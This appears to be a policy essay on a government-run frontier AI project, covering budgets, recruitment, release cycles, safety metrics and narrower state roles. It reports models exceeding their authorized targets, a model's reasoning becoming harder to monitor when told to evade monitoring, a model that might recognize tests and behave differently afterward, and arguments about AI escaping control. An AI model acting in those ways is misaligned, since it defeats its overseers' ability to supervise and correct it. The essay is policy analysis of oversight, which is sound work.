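Even at the slower rate, a budget that named a particular system would fund an obsolete one. Congress could avoid this by appropriating a lump sum and letting the program office choose what to buy, as it did for missile construction in the 1950s. The calculation is therefore a reason to avoid detailed budgets, not public funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2024) lists the length of the budget cycle and its effect on information technology among the subjects Congress might review.

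Late budgets are a separate problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2023) describes temporary funding measures as common recently. These usually keep an agency's funding near the previous year's level, which would badly hurt a program whose computing costs rise steeply each year.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). Federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, less than 1 percent of that amount. Some of the companies' money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but the gap would still be enormous without that spending.

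Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that spending the same share of the economy today as Apollo did in its peak year would cost about $244 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four companies invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of Apollo's peak year in about three and a half months.

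Companies can also change their plans faster. Amazon raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion between January and July, an increase about four times the agencies' total commitment to Genesis. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet told investors in April it expected to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026. Corporate funding may be less stable than these increases suggest, since investors could lose patience. A government might then be the only sponsor willing to continue, but that possibility is a weak reason to start a program now.

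If a government committed the money, Berg and Ho think it could speed up AI development considerably. In one calculation, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going to chips that deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Running all of these chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gives about 3 × 10^29. They settle on 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They think new gas plants could supply the 7.4 gigawatts of electricity the chips would need, which is more than New York City uses on average.

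Their schedule began in 2025 and assumed ample political support, so a project starting in 2027 would finish later. They also acknowledge that engineers need time for trial runs before attempting a run this large. Part of the gain requires little new money, because combining existing computers under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. The government would need the authority to take those computers from their owners.

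The United States could share the cost with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, allied governments and companies to build joint computing centers. It ranks a national project first for security, an allied one second and a private one last. Pooling would reduce what each country pays, but several legislatures would have to approve the money, each on its own timetable.

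### The people and the models

In-house expertise is the condition with the best evidence, and probably the hardest for a government AI project to meet. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise that found significant skepticism about direct government management, because AI specialists are scattered and private companies lead the field. The exercise collected opinions, but they are consistent with where experienced people work.

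Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complains that position papers on government AI are often six months out of date. He works in the AI infrastructure business, so he has some interest in the industry's side of the argument. Still, at a doubling time of four months, task length grows 2.8 times in six months. An official who knows AI well when they leave a company can lose touch with it within a year.

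Federal pay scales hold most technical salaries far below what frontier companies pay. Governments have found ways around their own pay scales before. Universal Credit's managers paid engineers above the standard rates, and Schriever hired Ramo-Wooldridge, which could ignore civil service rules. A modern equivalent would be an independent firm that paid market salaries and could not sell its own models. It would still struggle to recruit, because many researchers also want to work with very large computers, which few organizations have.

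Recruiting researchers with the right experience is a bigger problem than the number needed. Aschenbrenner's version of the project needs only a few hundred researchers, a small staff by government standards, but they are the people the companies would fight hardest to keep.

Government staff also need more access to the models than an ordinary subscription gives. The released version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program that exploits a software fault. When OpenAI ran the model without its usual safeguards, it scored 100 percent on a test of turning known faults into working attacks. An official using the released version could not have measured this ability. To find out why a model behaves as it does, staff would also need to examine its weights and training records. A project that built its own model would have all of this access from the start,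 but an office that only tests models must negotiate for it.

### Short releases and permanent mistakes

AI companies already practice iterative delivery. They release a working model, learn from what happens, and release another within months. GPT-6.1 Sol appeared on Epoch AI's benchmark in the same month that OpenAI released Astra.

British government computing projects move far more slowly. The 22 in NISTA's March 2026 portfolio take 10.7 years on average. A project of that length finishing in September 2026 would have started around the beginning of 2016, before researchers published the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

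The comparison is a little unfair, because NISTA counts a whole project and a model release is only one step. OpenAI started in December 2015, so by the same measure Astra took almost exactly as long. The important difference is that users had many working models along the way. A government can do this too, as the UK did with the second version of Universal Credit, but fixing the budget and specification at the start makes it harder.

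Short cycles can improve safety when a mistake is recoverable. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, Astra, did so in none of its runs.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and reported the result. As with the accident record of naval reactors, a count of zero also does not rule out rare failures.

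Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can rely on trial and error for much stronger systems, because it requires people to notice a failure and still be able to correct it. She argues that if an AI system more capable than its developers escaped their control, the loss of control would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. Releasing a small version to a few users might not help, because the danger could arise during training or while the system was being used only inside the project. New abilities can also surprise the developers. She therefore wants the project to gather evidence about how hard such systems are to control before it builds one, and to stop if the evidence is unfavorable.

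Developers could still learn by trial and error on weaker models, where mistakes do limited damage. The Hugging Face breach led to a better test without ending in a catastrophe. But this approach works only if weaker models have the same faults as stronger ones. A stronger model might recognize a test, pass it, and behave differently afterward, while an earlier version might not be capable enough to do that.

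Developers could also rely on experiments before any release, as the bomb and vaccine programs did. But an experiment on an AI system is harder to contain, because the system may act on its surroundings. Townhall blames developers' own experiments for the 2026 hacking incidents.

One can also reject the premise, since nobody has shown that a system will escape control permanently, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it is to keep AI systems behaving as intended. Her argument does not depend on the disaster being likely. If it is possible and nobody could repair it, a project has reason to demand strong evidence beforehand, as Naval Reactors does when it checks a component before it goes to sea. Reactor engineers, however, have the advantage of a mature theory of how their machines fail.

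### Building a model and building it safely

The five conditions concern whether a program produces what its sponsor asked for. A project could meet all of them, deliver a very capable model on time, and still be dangerous. The results OpenAI published for Astra and its predecessor show how a project can succeed at delivery without succeeding at safety.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Meaning of the change |
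|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics problems solved (corrected Tier 4) | 83.0 percent | 97.6 percent | More capable |
| Success at exploiting software faults from the previous three months | 5.5 percent | 39.0 percent | More useful to defenders and attackers |
| Runs that went beyond the authorized target | 48.2 percent | 0.0 percent | Safer on this test |
| Ease of monitoring the model's written reasoning | Easier | Harder, in tests that told it to evade monitoring | Harder to supervise |

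If a program office reported only the first row, the program would look like a great success. The second row could be progress or a new danger, depending on who gets access to the model. The last two rows support opposite conclusions, and deciding which matters more takes judgment.

A state project would therefore need separate targets for capability and safety, and someone other than the program head should decide whether it had met the safety targets. Otherwise, a head who had promised a delivery date would have a strong reason to choose the test that made the project look safest.

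### Narrower jobs for the state

A government can play a role in frontier AI without building a model itself. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts as plausible that enough investment could produce AGI and that armies would need it, but rejects the conclusion that the state must take over the research. Evaluating models, protecting them from theft and providing computing power are smaller tasks, and a government could more easily meet the conditions for each.

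| Task | A goal outsiders could check | What the state already has | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Whether a model exceeds a stated safety limit | Testing staff, most clearly in Britain | Access to unreleased models, and tests that expire |
| Security | Whether hired attackers can steal a dummy file of weights | Intelligence and counterespionage agencies | Companies must accept close supervision |
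| Computing | How much capacity researchers can use, and when | National laboratories with supercomputers | Cost, and equipment that ages quickly |

Evaluation suits iterative delivery well because a team can test one model, learn what the test missed and improve it before the next release. Evaluation also takes far less money than building a model, although the team has to keep replacing tests as scores approach 100 percent. Developers should not have access to the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of its 48 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had held back, so there is no sign that access helped it, but a public evaluator would not want to rely on access making no difference.

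Evaluators could also check companies' promises. Townhall proposes that developers use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve customers and researchers, instead of building better models, and that outside evaluators verify this. The evaluators would first need a careful definition of each use, because the same computers might answer a customer's question and then use the answer as training data.

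Security draws on skills that governments have and companies mostly lack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the forecasting exercise in the Washington Examiner also identified espionage as the companies' main weakness and security as a clear role for the government. Officials could measure progress by repeatedly hiring skilled attackers to attempt a theft, though repeated failures would not prove that a foreign intelligence service had also failed.

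Public computing would help universities and smaller firms that cannot afford their own. A data center can also open one hall at a time, so users would not have to wait for the whole project. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion in computing to the Genesis Mission, according to Townhall. That is about 0.3 percent of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026. The pledge could support a good deal of science, but it would not let the government train a model to compete with theirs.
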